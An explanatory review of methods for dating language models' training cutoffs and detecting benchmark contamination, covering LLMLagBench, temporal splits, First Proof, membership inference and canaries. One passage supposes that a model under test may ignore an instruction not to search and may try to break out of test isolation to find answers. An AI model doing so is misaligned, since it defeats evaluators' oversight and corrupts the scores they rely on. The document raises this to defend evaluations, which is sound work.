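RedPajama's training data is public, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for the reason. Over 80% of the copies of these Wikipedia pages were from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, because a new crawl also collects old pages. If a website copied a Wikipedia article in 2016 and never updated it, a 2023 crawl of that website will still collect the 2016 text.

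The other cause was that programs for removing duplicates had missed many copies. Some differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and others were identical. The 2023 version of an article typically appeared once, while older versions appeared several times. The Pile had the opposite balance, because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on the Pile without those repeats, its effective cutoff moved earlier.

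An effective cutoff shows which version of a source dominates the training data, so it can't rule out a smaller amount of later text. RedPajama's result suggested a cutoff in 2019, but its training data ended almost four years later. The method indicated the end date more accurately when Cheng and colleagues applied it to New York Times articles grouped by month of publication. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the Pile's crawls ended.

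Testers also need the probability the model assigns to each token of a text they choose, so the method works only on open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the method to five more models.

### Finding the break in a model's knowledge of the news

LLMLagBench needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model turn widely reported stories into about 8,400 questions. They then chose 1,713 by hand, about seven per week of news, rejecting those that someone could answer in advance, such as the date of a public holiday.

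A second use of the same language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. Its grades agreed well with those of two people on 500 questions. The benchmark then puts the scores in order of the events' dates and runs a program called PELT to find where the average changes. For changes in an average, PELT typically looks for the break dates that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² + β × (number of breaks)

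where yᵢ is the score on a question, ȳ is the average score between the two nearest breaks, and β is a penalty. Without the penalty, the program could fit the scores perfectly by putting a break after every question.

xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024, then its score fell sharply, which matches the company's reported cutoff of November 2024. As the score fell, refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%, so the test measured a change in behaviour as well as in knowledge. A model may refuse to answer questions about later events even if it could get some of them right. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore separately measures a model's accuracy on financial facts it denies knowing.

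Most of the models had two or more breaks. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The last break fits the reported cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier break may mark the end of a first phase of training, followed by selective updates.

That explanation is doubtful, because at least 13 of the tested models, from nine companies, have a break in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may have become harder around then, or many models may know less about recent events because people had written less about them by the time of training. A model's last break is therefore better evidence of its cutoff than an earlier break it shares with other companies' models.

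### Three dates for gpt-oss-120b

LLMLagBench found a single break for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, in September 2023. The benchmark's results table lists the developer's stated cutoff as July 2024, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page for programmers gives 1 June 2024. The testers also prompted the model for its cutoff and got September 2021.

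The model's answer, September 2021, is the least useful of these dates. It is also the cutoff OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and a model from another developer, OpenChat, gave the same answer. The models that gave this answer may have learned it from ChatGPT conversations, which are common on the web.

The gap of about nine months between the measured date and OpenAI's date doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. Even before the break, the model averaged only 0.72 out of 2. It recalled little news from any period, so the test could easily have missed a small amount of training text from 2024. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had its break five weeks earlier, although the model card gives both models the same cutoff. A correct answer about an unpredictable event in autumn 2024 would be much stronger evidence against OpenAI's date than a gap like this.

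### Models with several cutoffs or none

Developers often use newer material for post-training, the further training that teaches a model to answer questions, than for pre-training on a huge collection of text. One date can't describe both. Developers' statements about recent models differ widely in what they cover:

| Model | What the developer has published |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Pre-training data to September 2025, post-training data to May 2026 |
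| Claude Haiku 4.5 | "Reliable" knowledge to February 2025, training data to July 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 for both |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Some data collected no later than about May 2025 |
| Kimi K2.6 | No date |

The Nemotron dates come from NVIDIA's model card (NVIDIA, 2026), which also gives December 2025 as the end of training data collection. Accurate answers about an event in March 2026 would be consistent with the post-training date but not with the other two. The card also lists over 400 billion tokens of web text that other models had rewritten. Rewriting can add facts from the other model's training, so the new text may contain information from after the original page's date.

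Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines the reliable cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data five months after the reliable cutoff. Someone testing for contamination needs the later date, because a benchmark question from May 2025 could be in the training data even if the model knows little else about that month.

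*BioStudyBench* lists the exact cutoff dates for the two GPT-6 models. It used only papers from after June 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any model it tested. Testers can't select papers this way when developers publish no cutoff. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), which looks for signs that models had learned from well-known test sets, used recent datasets for comparison. It could not rule out that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had learned from those datasets too, because neither model has a published cutoff.

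When a developer reports no training cutoff, researchers sometimes use a measured date instead. For example, *Re-Search* (2026) lists December 2024 for a Qwen3.6 model, an estimate from *HindsightBench* (2026), which asks models to recall the outcomes of dated events. *HindsightBench* also estimated a cutoff of July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two months after the date in DeepSeek's statement. This doesn't contradict the statement, which covers only some of the data.

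### Telling recall from inference

A model can also be right about a later event because it inferred the outcome, and its written reasoning doesn't settle whether it inferred or remembered it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) told models to ignore what they had learned after a certain date. On a question about Russia and Ukraine from before their cutoffs, the models were right every time and cited historical base rates. On a question about Israel and Lebanon from after the cutoff, one of them reasoned the same way and forecast poorly. On the first question, the model had probably used base rates to justify an outcome it already knew.

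Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tried to separate recall from inference by varying the training cutoff. They used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with cutoffs at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. They asked each model whether the first official estimate of US economic growth for a given quarter between 2000 and 2024 was above 2%.

They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter as more likely to be strong than a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5. As a baseline, they put each question to the ChronoGPT version trained only on text from before the year of the official estimate. This baseline scored 0.48. But the version with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onward, although it could not have known those results. Models can apparently reach that score from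 general associations with dates and periods, so it is not evidence of recall.

Seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them beat the baseline by more than chance would explain, after correction for seven comparisons. These models probably recall which years had strong growth, but the data were not enough to establish whether they recall individual quarters.

The ordinary models also differ from ChronoGPT in other ways, and most are larger. A cleaner test compares one model's scores on outcomes from before and after its own cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues did this with five versions from two families of small models. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, all compatible with zero, and three of the five versions scored higher on outcomes from after their cutoff. The ChronoGPT version with a 2024 cutoff scored 0.64 overall, the same as the version with a 2011 cutoff.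 Varying the cutoff is in principle a good way to isolate recall, but these models were too weak, and 100 quarters too few, for a conclusive result.

They also tested whether recall made economic forecasts more accurate when the models read statements and minutes from the US central bank's rate-setting committee. The largest gain over the baseline was 3.4%, but the test could reliably detect only gains of about 9% or more, so a forecasting test of this size would miss a modest benefit from later knowledge.

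The baseline also helps check cutoffs. Before treating correct answers about April as proof, a tester can ask the same questions of an open model that was already public in March. If that model does equally well, the questions were too easy to guess.

When developers publish the training text, researchers can search it directly instead of inferring the end date from the model's answers. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the main pre-training data of the open model OLMo-2 for distinctive 14-word phrases from the committee's documents. They found phrases from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released in 2023 or later. The latest matching document was dated 2 November 2022, a year before the cutoff on the model card. This result dates only one source within the data, and text the search missed may still be there in another form.

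### How precise a check can be

An open model's training cutoff can't be later than the release of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone can hash the weights on the day of release and anchor the hash, and nothing written later can have influenced that file. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 11 August 2026, so a question first written on 12 August can't be in its training data, whatever cutoff the model card lists. Outsiders can't prove this for a closed model, because they can't tell whether the company has changed it since release.

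Within that limit, knowledge tests can often estimate to within a few months when a model's general news coverage ends. The last break LLMLagBench found was in the reported cutoff month for GPT-4o and one month earlier for Claude Sonnet 4. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 both have a reported cutoff of August 2024, but the last break was in May for the larger model and January for the smaller one, so a weaker model can seem to have an earlier cutoff.

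Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option questions about financial news for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 for *FinCutBench*. With this many questions, a model that is only guessing will usually score between 19% and 31%, so a moderate drop in knowledge is visible within a single month. They fit a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level, and they report the last month at the high level and the first at the low one. To test how stable the second date is, they repeat the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions, and they call the date "tight" if the middle 90% of results span no more than six months.

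### How a developer could defeat a check

A developer that wants its scores on new benchmarks to look uncontaminated has a reason to report a cutoff that is too early. A correct answer about a later event can expose the false date, so the developer would have to prevent such answers. It could train the model to refuse questions about events after the reported cutoff. Multiple-choice questions that don't allow a refusal, or the model's token probabilities, might still reveal that it was trained on later text. A company that runs a closed model could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to an older model.

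Keeping later news out of the training data while adding other late material would be more effective. Suppose the developer stopped collecting general web pages in January but downloaded several mathematics forums in May. Such forums rarely discuss the news, so the model would fail every news question from February onward, and LLMLagBench would put its break around January, even if the training data included the group's question and answer. This could also happen without any intent to deceive, if the January date covered only pre-training and the forums were part of post-training.

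One test of the January cutoff is to ask the group's model about unpredictable events in April, with search switched off, and to publish every question. If the model answered several correctly, the group could no longer rely on the cutoff. If it answered none correctly, the cutoff would be more plausible, but only records made during training could show that the March page was not in the data.

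## Do dates show that a model had not seen a benchmark?

If the January cutoff is correct, the research group could test the model on many questions instead of one, some published before the cutoff and some after. Researchers call this comparison a temporal split. If the model answers 70% of the older questions correctly but only 50% of the newer ones, they usually conclude that it had learned some of the older ones in training. If the two scores match, they usually conclude that it hadn't learned any of them.

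LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming contest problems, made the method well known. Its first release had 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024, and several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did clearly worse on problems published after their cutoffs. Two newer benchmarks, LemmaBench and arXivMath, also use recent material. According to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), both take their problems from recent papers because of the risk of contamination.

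The reasoning behind a temporal split depends on three assumptions:

1. No question existed, in any form, before the date attached to it.
2. The training data really ends at the reported cutoff.
3. The older and newer questions would be equally hard for a model that had seen none of them.

A model's reported training cutoff can be wrong or cover only part of its training. The model may then have seen questions from both before and after the cutoff, which would hide a drop in its scores. Question dates are even harder to check, because hardly anyone can prove that a question did not exist earlier.

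### Running out of new questions

Each new model has a later cutoff, so fewer existing benchmark questions are newer than the cutoff. All 400 problems in the first release of LiveCodeBench are too old to test a model with a 2026 cutoff.

*SGAnalog* (Li and Ding, 2026) shows how quickly this happens. The benchmark uses open-source circuits from Tiny Tapeout, which lets people have small chips made in shared manufacturing runs. In one test, a model must list the components and connections in a picture of a circuit diagram. The dates for the 66 tasks come from code commits.

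| Model | Reported cutoff | Tasks after the cutoff | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 38 | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 36 | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 13 | 62.3% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 13 | 45.3% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 0 | 51.5% | – |

A temporal split can't test Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5 got four of its 13 newer tasks right, which is compatible with a true success rate from 9% to 61%. A tester would need roughly 1,600 questions on each side of the cutoff to have a good chance of detecting a five-point drop in a score near 50%.

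### Old material with new dates

The commit dates in SGAnalog are for the versions that designers submitted for manufacturing. Li and Ding acknowledge that earlier versions of a design may already have been online. Designers also resubmit parts of old circuits and copy one another's projects. Only 273 of the 425 complete designs in the full collection have distinct circuit structures. A common tutorial circuit could therefore have a 2026 date and still be identical to one that a model learned years earlier.

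Forgers could exploit this weakness in two ways. A benchmark's author could put new dates on old questions, and no timestamp would expose that. Or someone who wants to discredit a benchmark could publish backdated copies of its questions to make them seem available before the cutoff. Critics could guard against this by accepting only copies that have an anchor or an independent snapshot from before the cutoff.

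### A test of the method on 1,643 questions

*Test of Time* examined whether scores really drop at the cutoff. The study collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from them into questions. Each question had one definite answer and required more than five steps of reasoning. People checked 1,690 questions and rejected 47, which left 1,643 from 1,098 papers.

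Eight models from four developers answered the questions without web search. Their cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025, so the dividing date differed by model. The average score rose by 2.19 percentage points after those dates, with a 95% range of 0.61 to 3.78, whereas it should have dropped if the models had remembered the papers.

The rise is less certain than this range suggests. The researchers treated 16 results, one for each model in each subject, as independent, but all eight models answered the same questions, so a run of easy papers in 2025 would have raised all their scores together. Most of the rise came from physics, where every model improved, by 3.6 points on average. In mathematics the average rise was 0.8 points, and two models dropped, by 3.5 and 5.2 points. The researchers call the rise an open question and suggest that the growing number of papers may include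 more trivial ones, which would lead to easier questions.

The same papers gave a different result when the questions required the exact words. The researchers removed five important terms from each abstract and asked models to fill them in. On 400 papers, three models scored 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. These drops are weak evidence on their own, because chance could easily produce a four-point difference with about 2,000 blanks. Three other models, tested on abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

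Next, o4-mini rewrote the 400 LiveCodeBench problems with new names, settings and values, but kept the solution method. For example, a problem about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on original problems published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but their scores on the rewritten problems showed no clear drop after the cutoffs.

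Rewriting had less effect on questions about news events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's drop only shrank, from 7.6 points to 5.0. This is plausible, since a model can't deduce who won an election and must have learned the result, however the question is worded.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

To find out why rewriting has this effect, the researchers turned to OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and picked 40 papers from that data. For each paper, they wrote a fill-in question and had a model generate a reasoning question. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much a little extra training on a document *z* would change the model's answer:

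influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f* · (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the log-probability the model gives to the answer, and *L*(*z*) is its prediction error on the document. The symbol ∇ shows how each quantity responds to small changes in the model's weights. The matrix *G* corrects for the model being more sensitive to some changes than to others, and λ*I* keeps the calculation stable. A document gets a high score if learning it would make the answer more likely.

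The researchers ranked 10,000 training documents by this score. For the fill-in questions, the source paper ranked first in 31 of 40 cases and was always in the top three. For the generated questions, it ranked first in 7 cases and in the top three in 10. Forty papers is a small sample, but the gap is far too large to be luck. OLMo 2 had certainly learned from all 40 papers, yet this method usually couldn't connect a question to its source paper when another model had generated the question from a theorem.

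### What a drop can mean

Suppose that, without having seen any of the questions, a model would score *a*₁ on the older ones and *a*₂ on the newer ones. Suppose also that memory adds *m* points to its score on the older ones. Then the change at the cutoff is

*a*₂ − (*a*₁ + *m*) = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) − *m*

A temporal split measures only the combined effect of memory and any difference in difficulty between older and newer questions. A ten-point drop on the newer questions could mean that memory added ten points to the older score, or that the newer questions were ten points harder. If the newer questions were five points easier and memory added five points to the older score, the two scores would be the same, even though the model had seen the older questions.

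Newer questions can be harder for a model because they involve newer things. A programming problem may require a software library released after the cutoff, and a model that doesn't know the library will fail even if it never memorised any older problems.

An older model can help separate the effects of difficulty and memory. In SGAnalog, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse on the 13 newest tasks, which could be because they had memorized older tasks or because the newest ones are harder. Li and Ding warn that difficulty differs between older and newer tasks, so they do not treat such gaps as estimates of contamination. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported cutoff was a year earlier, so if that date is right, it had seen neither the 13 newest tasks nor the 23 before them. If it also did worse on the 13 than on the 23, the newest tasks are probably harder. This check assumes that the extra difficulty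 affects older and newer models equally, and 13 tasks are too few to be sure.

Changing the wording of questions has a similar problem. When Li and Ding removed the designers' labels from the diagrams, Claude Opus 5's share of exact answers fell from 51.5% to 36.4%. The model might have recognised circuits by their labels, but labels also make wires easier to follow across a drawing.

### Five kinds of contamination

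*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by which precautions fail to prevent it. These types can also be used to tell when a question's date helps rule out contamination.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Does it help if the question is newer than the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question or its answer, in any form | The forum post with the answer | Yes, if no earlier copy exists |
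| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the question | A paper that proves the result | Only if the source is also newer |
| Temporal | The outcome that the model should predict | A report of an election result | Only if the outcome was unknown at the cutoff |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Worked examples with other numbers | No |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | The group's web page, found through a search | No |

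Many testers keep their questions secret instead of relying on dates. Angulo and colleagues argue that a withheld test prevents only direct contamination. Suppose a hospital uses published case reports to write private questions about rare diseases. Models have not seen the questions, but they may have learned the case reports. If a question asks a model to predict which gene causes a disease from evidence available in 2015, a model trained later may already know which gene researchers found. The questions may also follow a pattern so common in training data that a model can answer without the intended reasoning. If the model can search the web during the test, it may find the case reports.

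Whether such knowledge counts as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A model that assists doctors should know the case reports, so recalling them is fair in a test of medical knowledge, but not in a test of whether the model can diagnose a disease that nobody has described.

Few published scores come with enough information to judge this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 38 documents that report test scores, including benchmark papers and developers' reports on new models. Only two fully described a precaution against direct contamination, and three did so for temporal contamination. None addressed all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed, particularly about contamination during a test, so these counts are rough.

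### Paraphrased copies

Angulo and colleagues count a paraphrased question as direct contamination, because keeping the original secret would have prevented the paraphrase too. In a 2023 study they cite, Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions. Its scores rose to the level of GPT-4, a much stronger model. Filters that look for matching runs of words missed the rephrased questions.

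The rewritten array problem shows why such filters fail. The original and the version about weights never share more than three words in a row, so a filter that looks for eight, like the one used for K2-Horizon, would find no match.

Paraphrasing can also mislead people who rely on dates. If a benchmark's author has a language model reword old contest problems and publishes them today, the wording is new, but the solutions have been online for years. The problems may pass a word filter and show no drop in scores at the model's training cutoff. The missing drop could mean that the rewording keeps the model from matching the problems to ones in its training data, in which case the scores may be fair. It could also mean that the model is using solution methods from its training data on the newer problems as well as the older ones.

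### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web during a test may score the same on questions from before and after its cutoff, because it can look up the new answers as easily as the old ones.

The answer may even be in the files the tester supplied. Angulo and colleagues describe coding tests in which the project's history included the later change that fixed the bug. A model that reads this history can copy the fix without an internet connection.

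Benchmark authors can't guarantee that no model will look up the answers during a test, because that depends on how each tester runs it. The same model could take the test fairly without internet access but look up the answers with it. Testers should therefore remove answers from the files, cut off the network and read the record of what the model did. Angulo and colleagues do not count telling the model not to look things up as a precaution, because the model may not comply. They also recommend monitoring separately for attempts to break through the isolation, which a very capable model might manage. Li and Ding gave their models no tools, so the models could not search.

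### First Proof and its encrypted answers

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out earlier copies by asking questions whose answers nobody had published. Eleven mathematicians chose ten problems from their own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less. On 5 February 2026 they posted their encrypted answers online and invited anyone to try the problems with an AI system. They released the answers on 13 February.

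The encrypted file worked as a commitment. Anyone who had saved a copy on 5 February could check on the 13th that the mathematicians had not changed their answers after seeing what the models produced. With some encryption methods, though, a cheat can prepare one file that decrypts to two different texts with two different keys. Publishing a hash of the answers would avoid that problem.

But the encryption could not show that the answers were new to the models. After the test, the mathematicians described older material related to several of the problems:

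- A short sketch of the proof for problem 1 had been on its author's homepage for some time. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.
- Problem 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author had published with two colleagues in 2024.
- The main idea in the best model answer to problem 10 was in a paper from 2016. The problem's author had not known of it and found it only by searching after reading the answer.

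Problems 9 and 10 were also the ones for which the public models' best answers in the mathematicians' own trials were correct or essentially correct. This shows that an unpublished answer can follow easily from a published one, but it doesn't prove that the models copied. The answer to problem 9 came from a model that had been told not to search the web, and its proof differed from the author's.

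The encryption also could not show who had seen the questions. The mathematicians had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models in the preceding weeks. They opted out of having their chats used for training, but understood that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

The FAS Current's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes one attempt on all ten with an internal model. OpenAI judged five of the proofs likely to be correct. It initially supported a sixth but changed its mind after reading the official commentary. Its staff had sometimes suggested strategies, asked for more detail after experts commented, and chosen the best of several attempts. This help made it hard to tell how much the models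 had done on their own.

OpenAI was still training this model when the questions came out. It solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. A temporal split requires training to end before the questions' date, so it makes no sense here. OpenAI does not report adding any text from that week, but only the secrecy of the answers could have kept them out of the training data.

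### What the second batch changed

For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves. They accepted four systems, all built on publicly available models, and gave each 24 hours without human help. About 30 mathematicians then graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

The organisers also tried harder to keep the problems private. Contributors could discuss them with an AI system only through a service that kept no data. In these early trials, the models found published results from which the answers to two candidate problems followed easily, so the organisers dropped both. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they later tested, was not available through such a service, so they could not try the problems on it beforehand.

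The four systems produced 39 solutions, and 17 of them passed, meaning they needed at most minor corrections. ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models, passed six problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five. Between them, the four systems passed seven of the ten problems.

The models clearly had access to proofs closely related to the test's problems. Nature said the problems did not appear in the training data, which may be true of them as written. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had answered in a 2025 paper. Schwartz worded the problem so that a solver could not simply cite the paper. Three systems solved it by adapting the old proof, and some of their solutions reused the proof's terms and even its labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*, mostly without credit.

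Angulo and colleagues would call this derivative contamination if the models had learned the paper in training, and acquired contamination if they found it during the test. The test computers allowed limited downloads, including papers, so either is possible. Contamination did not necessarily make the test unfair, since mathematicians also adapt known proofs. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier solution could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone without it might need years. A pass on problem 2 is therefore good evidence that a system can recognise and adapt a proof, but poor evidence that it could have invented one.

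Problem 5 gave better evidence of originality. ProofCouncil's solution took a different approach from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. A system that had obtained the hidden answer would have been unlikely to produce this proof instead, though ProofCouncil could still have drawn on other published work.

### After the answers are public

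Keeping an answer secret protects a problem only until someone publishes the answer. The human solutions to the second batch went online on 10 June 2026. In October, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported that a system called Ansatz had passed all ten problems, one of them with only a partial result. Model-based checkers, not referees, verified the nine full solutions. Because the human solutions were already public, this score can be compared with the June scores only if Ansatz could not access those solutions.

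People who reuse the material must themselves keep models from finding the answers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents look for errors in solutions from the second batch. The referees' reports, which list the errors, are public. The researchers left web search on but blocked GitHub and the First Proof site, and they checked which other sites the agents visited.

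First Proof avoids this by using new problems for each batch. According to its *Third Batch* (2026), contributors submitted the ten problems for that batch in August and September 2026, after the 30 April cutoff reported for GPT-6 Astra. In tests in early October, ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, an open model, solved none.

OpenAI's entry went from five problems in June to seven in October. Easier problems or different grading could explain part of that change. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining the two batches' results because both the problems and the scoring changed. For example, the third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and wrong answers could receive negative scores. Giving an older model the new problems under the same rules would help separate these effects, provided it had no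 access to the published solutions. First Proof (2026) plans its next batch for the first half of January 2027.

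## Can tests on a model show that it was trained on a given text?

The research group and its critic can query the model, but they can't search its training data. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to try to determine whether a particular text was in that data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried it on commercial classification models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). One of their datasets came from hospital discharge records, where just learning that a person's record was included would breach that person's privacy.

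The simplest test for a language model takes low perplexity, meaning that the model predicts the text well, as a sign that it was trained on the text. But plain sentences have low perplexity even if the model wasn't trained on them, so refined versions try to correct for this. One compares the perplexity with how far a compression program can shrink the text, and another uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probability.

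### Recognising the period instead of the text

Researchers measure how well such a test works by trying it on texts that were in the training data ("members") and texts that were not ("non-members"). When developers keep the training data secret, researchers have often chosen these texts by date. The dataset WikiMIA took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A test can then score well by detecting which period a text comes from, even if it can't tell whether the model was trained on that text.

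Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how large this problem was by sorting the texts without using any model's output. On WikiMIA, one of their "blind" tests classified a text as a member if it mentioned no date after 2022. This test found 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best published test that used a model found 43.2%, and a simple classifier based on which words appeared in the text found 94.7%.

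Blind tests beat the best published results on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined. Four of them show the range:

| Test set | False alarms allowed | Members found using the model | Members found blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, all earlier years against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
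| Research papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Narrowing the gap between the dates to a month removed most, but not all, of the advantage. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from one conference's template. GPT-4's release and the conference's deadline were both that March.

If a blind test succeeds, the other tests' scores are no evidence that those tests used information from the model, though they may have. To find out, researchers have to choose at random which texts go into the training data, so that the texts included and those left out differ in no other way.

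Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, made several reworded versions of each of four benchmarks, chose one version of each at random, and included it once in 6.7 billion tokens of further training for a small model. They used five standard tests to try to tell the chosen versions from the others, and all five had an AUC of about 0.5, the same as guessing. An earlier evaluation by Duan and colleagues, cited by Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, also found that such tests did no better than chance on pieces of pre-training data. Models memorize texts better when the texts are repeated many times in training, so these results mainly count against using the tests on rare texts, such as a single forum post.

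### The world without the text

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better tests would not solve the whole problem. Suppose the model predicts the October post surprisingly well. To treat this as proof, the critic must know how often a model that had not learned from the post would predict it just as well. Measuring that would mean training the same model many times without the post. Outsiders lack the data and the training procedure, and even with both, repeating the training would be far too expensive.

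Critics usually compare the post with other texts instead, but that doesn't measure how often the test would give a false alarm on the post itself. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that, by chance, the test flags as training data in half of all models that weren't trained on it, while it never wrongly flags any other text. A tester who checks only the other texts will measure a false alarm rate of zero, even though the rate for the disputed text is one in two.

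Comparing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff also relies on the reported cutoff being correct, and it can only test texts from around that date. The developer may have last collected the website the texts come from a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested texts were in the training data.

An author could instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues argue against this with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every passage of the books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because it has learned from reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. Publishing the books changed the rest of the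 web, so the comparison can't show whether the model was trained on the books themselves.

The same could happen with the forum post if other people discussed the answer. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often mistake close neighbours of training examples for training examples. They describe how an accused company could use this in court by showing a jury how often the auditor's test is wrong about similar examples.

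Zhang and colleagues accept long exact reproduction as evidence that a model was trained on a text. If the critic gives the model the first sentence of the post and the model reproduces the next 50 words exactly, chance is not a plausible explanation, because so many other continuations were possible. This holds only if the critic did not put those words in the prompt or try a huge number of prompts. A one-number answer is too short to count as such evidence, since the model could have worked it out.

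### A canary drawn at random

An author can avoid the problem of the missing comparison by adding something random to the text before publishing it. A canary is a random string planted in a text for this purpose. If a model has learned the string, that shows it was trained on the text.

Suppose the research group generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of its web page. Later it measures the model's perplexity on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the model never saw the page or a copy, the choice of string had no influence on the ranking. The planted string is equally likely to be in any position, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

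More generally, with N candidates, the chance that the planted one is among the top k is at most

k / N

A model ranks the strings in some order, and at most k of them can be in the top k, so a random draw picks one of those with probability at most k/N. This holds for any ranking, so the group doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. But if the group tests 50 unrelated models, the chance that at least one ranks the string first by luck is about 5%.

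The 1 in 1,000 figure depends on the group having fixed all the candidates and made a fair draw before publication. Otherwise it has several ways to cheat:

- It can pick the other 999 strings after seeing the model, keeping only ones that the model finds less predictable than the planted string.
- It can try all the candidates on the developer's previous model and plant the favourite, which the next model may also prefer without having seen the page.
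- It can find a string that the finished model happens to prefer and add it to a backdated copy of the page.

Experiments with watermarks inside models, a related technique for proving ownership, show how well such cheating works. In *MeMark* (2026), a false claimant who could adjust only the input that triggers the watermark matched 18 of 32 bits. A claimant who could also inspect the model and then choose which bits to check matched all 32. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes a timestamped commitment as a defence against evidence that someone forged after seeing a model. *MeMark* adds that registering many keys raises the chance that one will match by accident, so the number of commitments must also be public.

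The group could therefore proceed as follows:

1. It writes a numbered list of 1,000 random strings and anchors the list's hash.
2. It announces that a particular future value from a public random beacon will select the number.
3. It plants the selected string and has an independent archive capture the page.
4. It keeps the other strings secret until after the test, then reveals the list.

If the other strings leaked, the model could learn them as well, which would make the planted one harder to detect.

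This arrangement also tests the reported cutoff. If the beacon selected the string on 12 March, no text written before then could have singled it out from the other 999. A model that ranks it first was therefore probably trained on something written after the selection, which would contradict a January cutoff.

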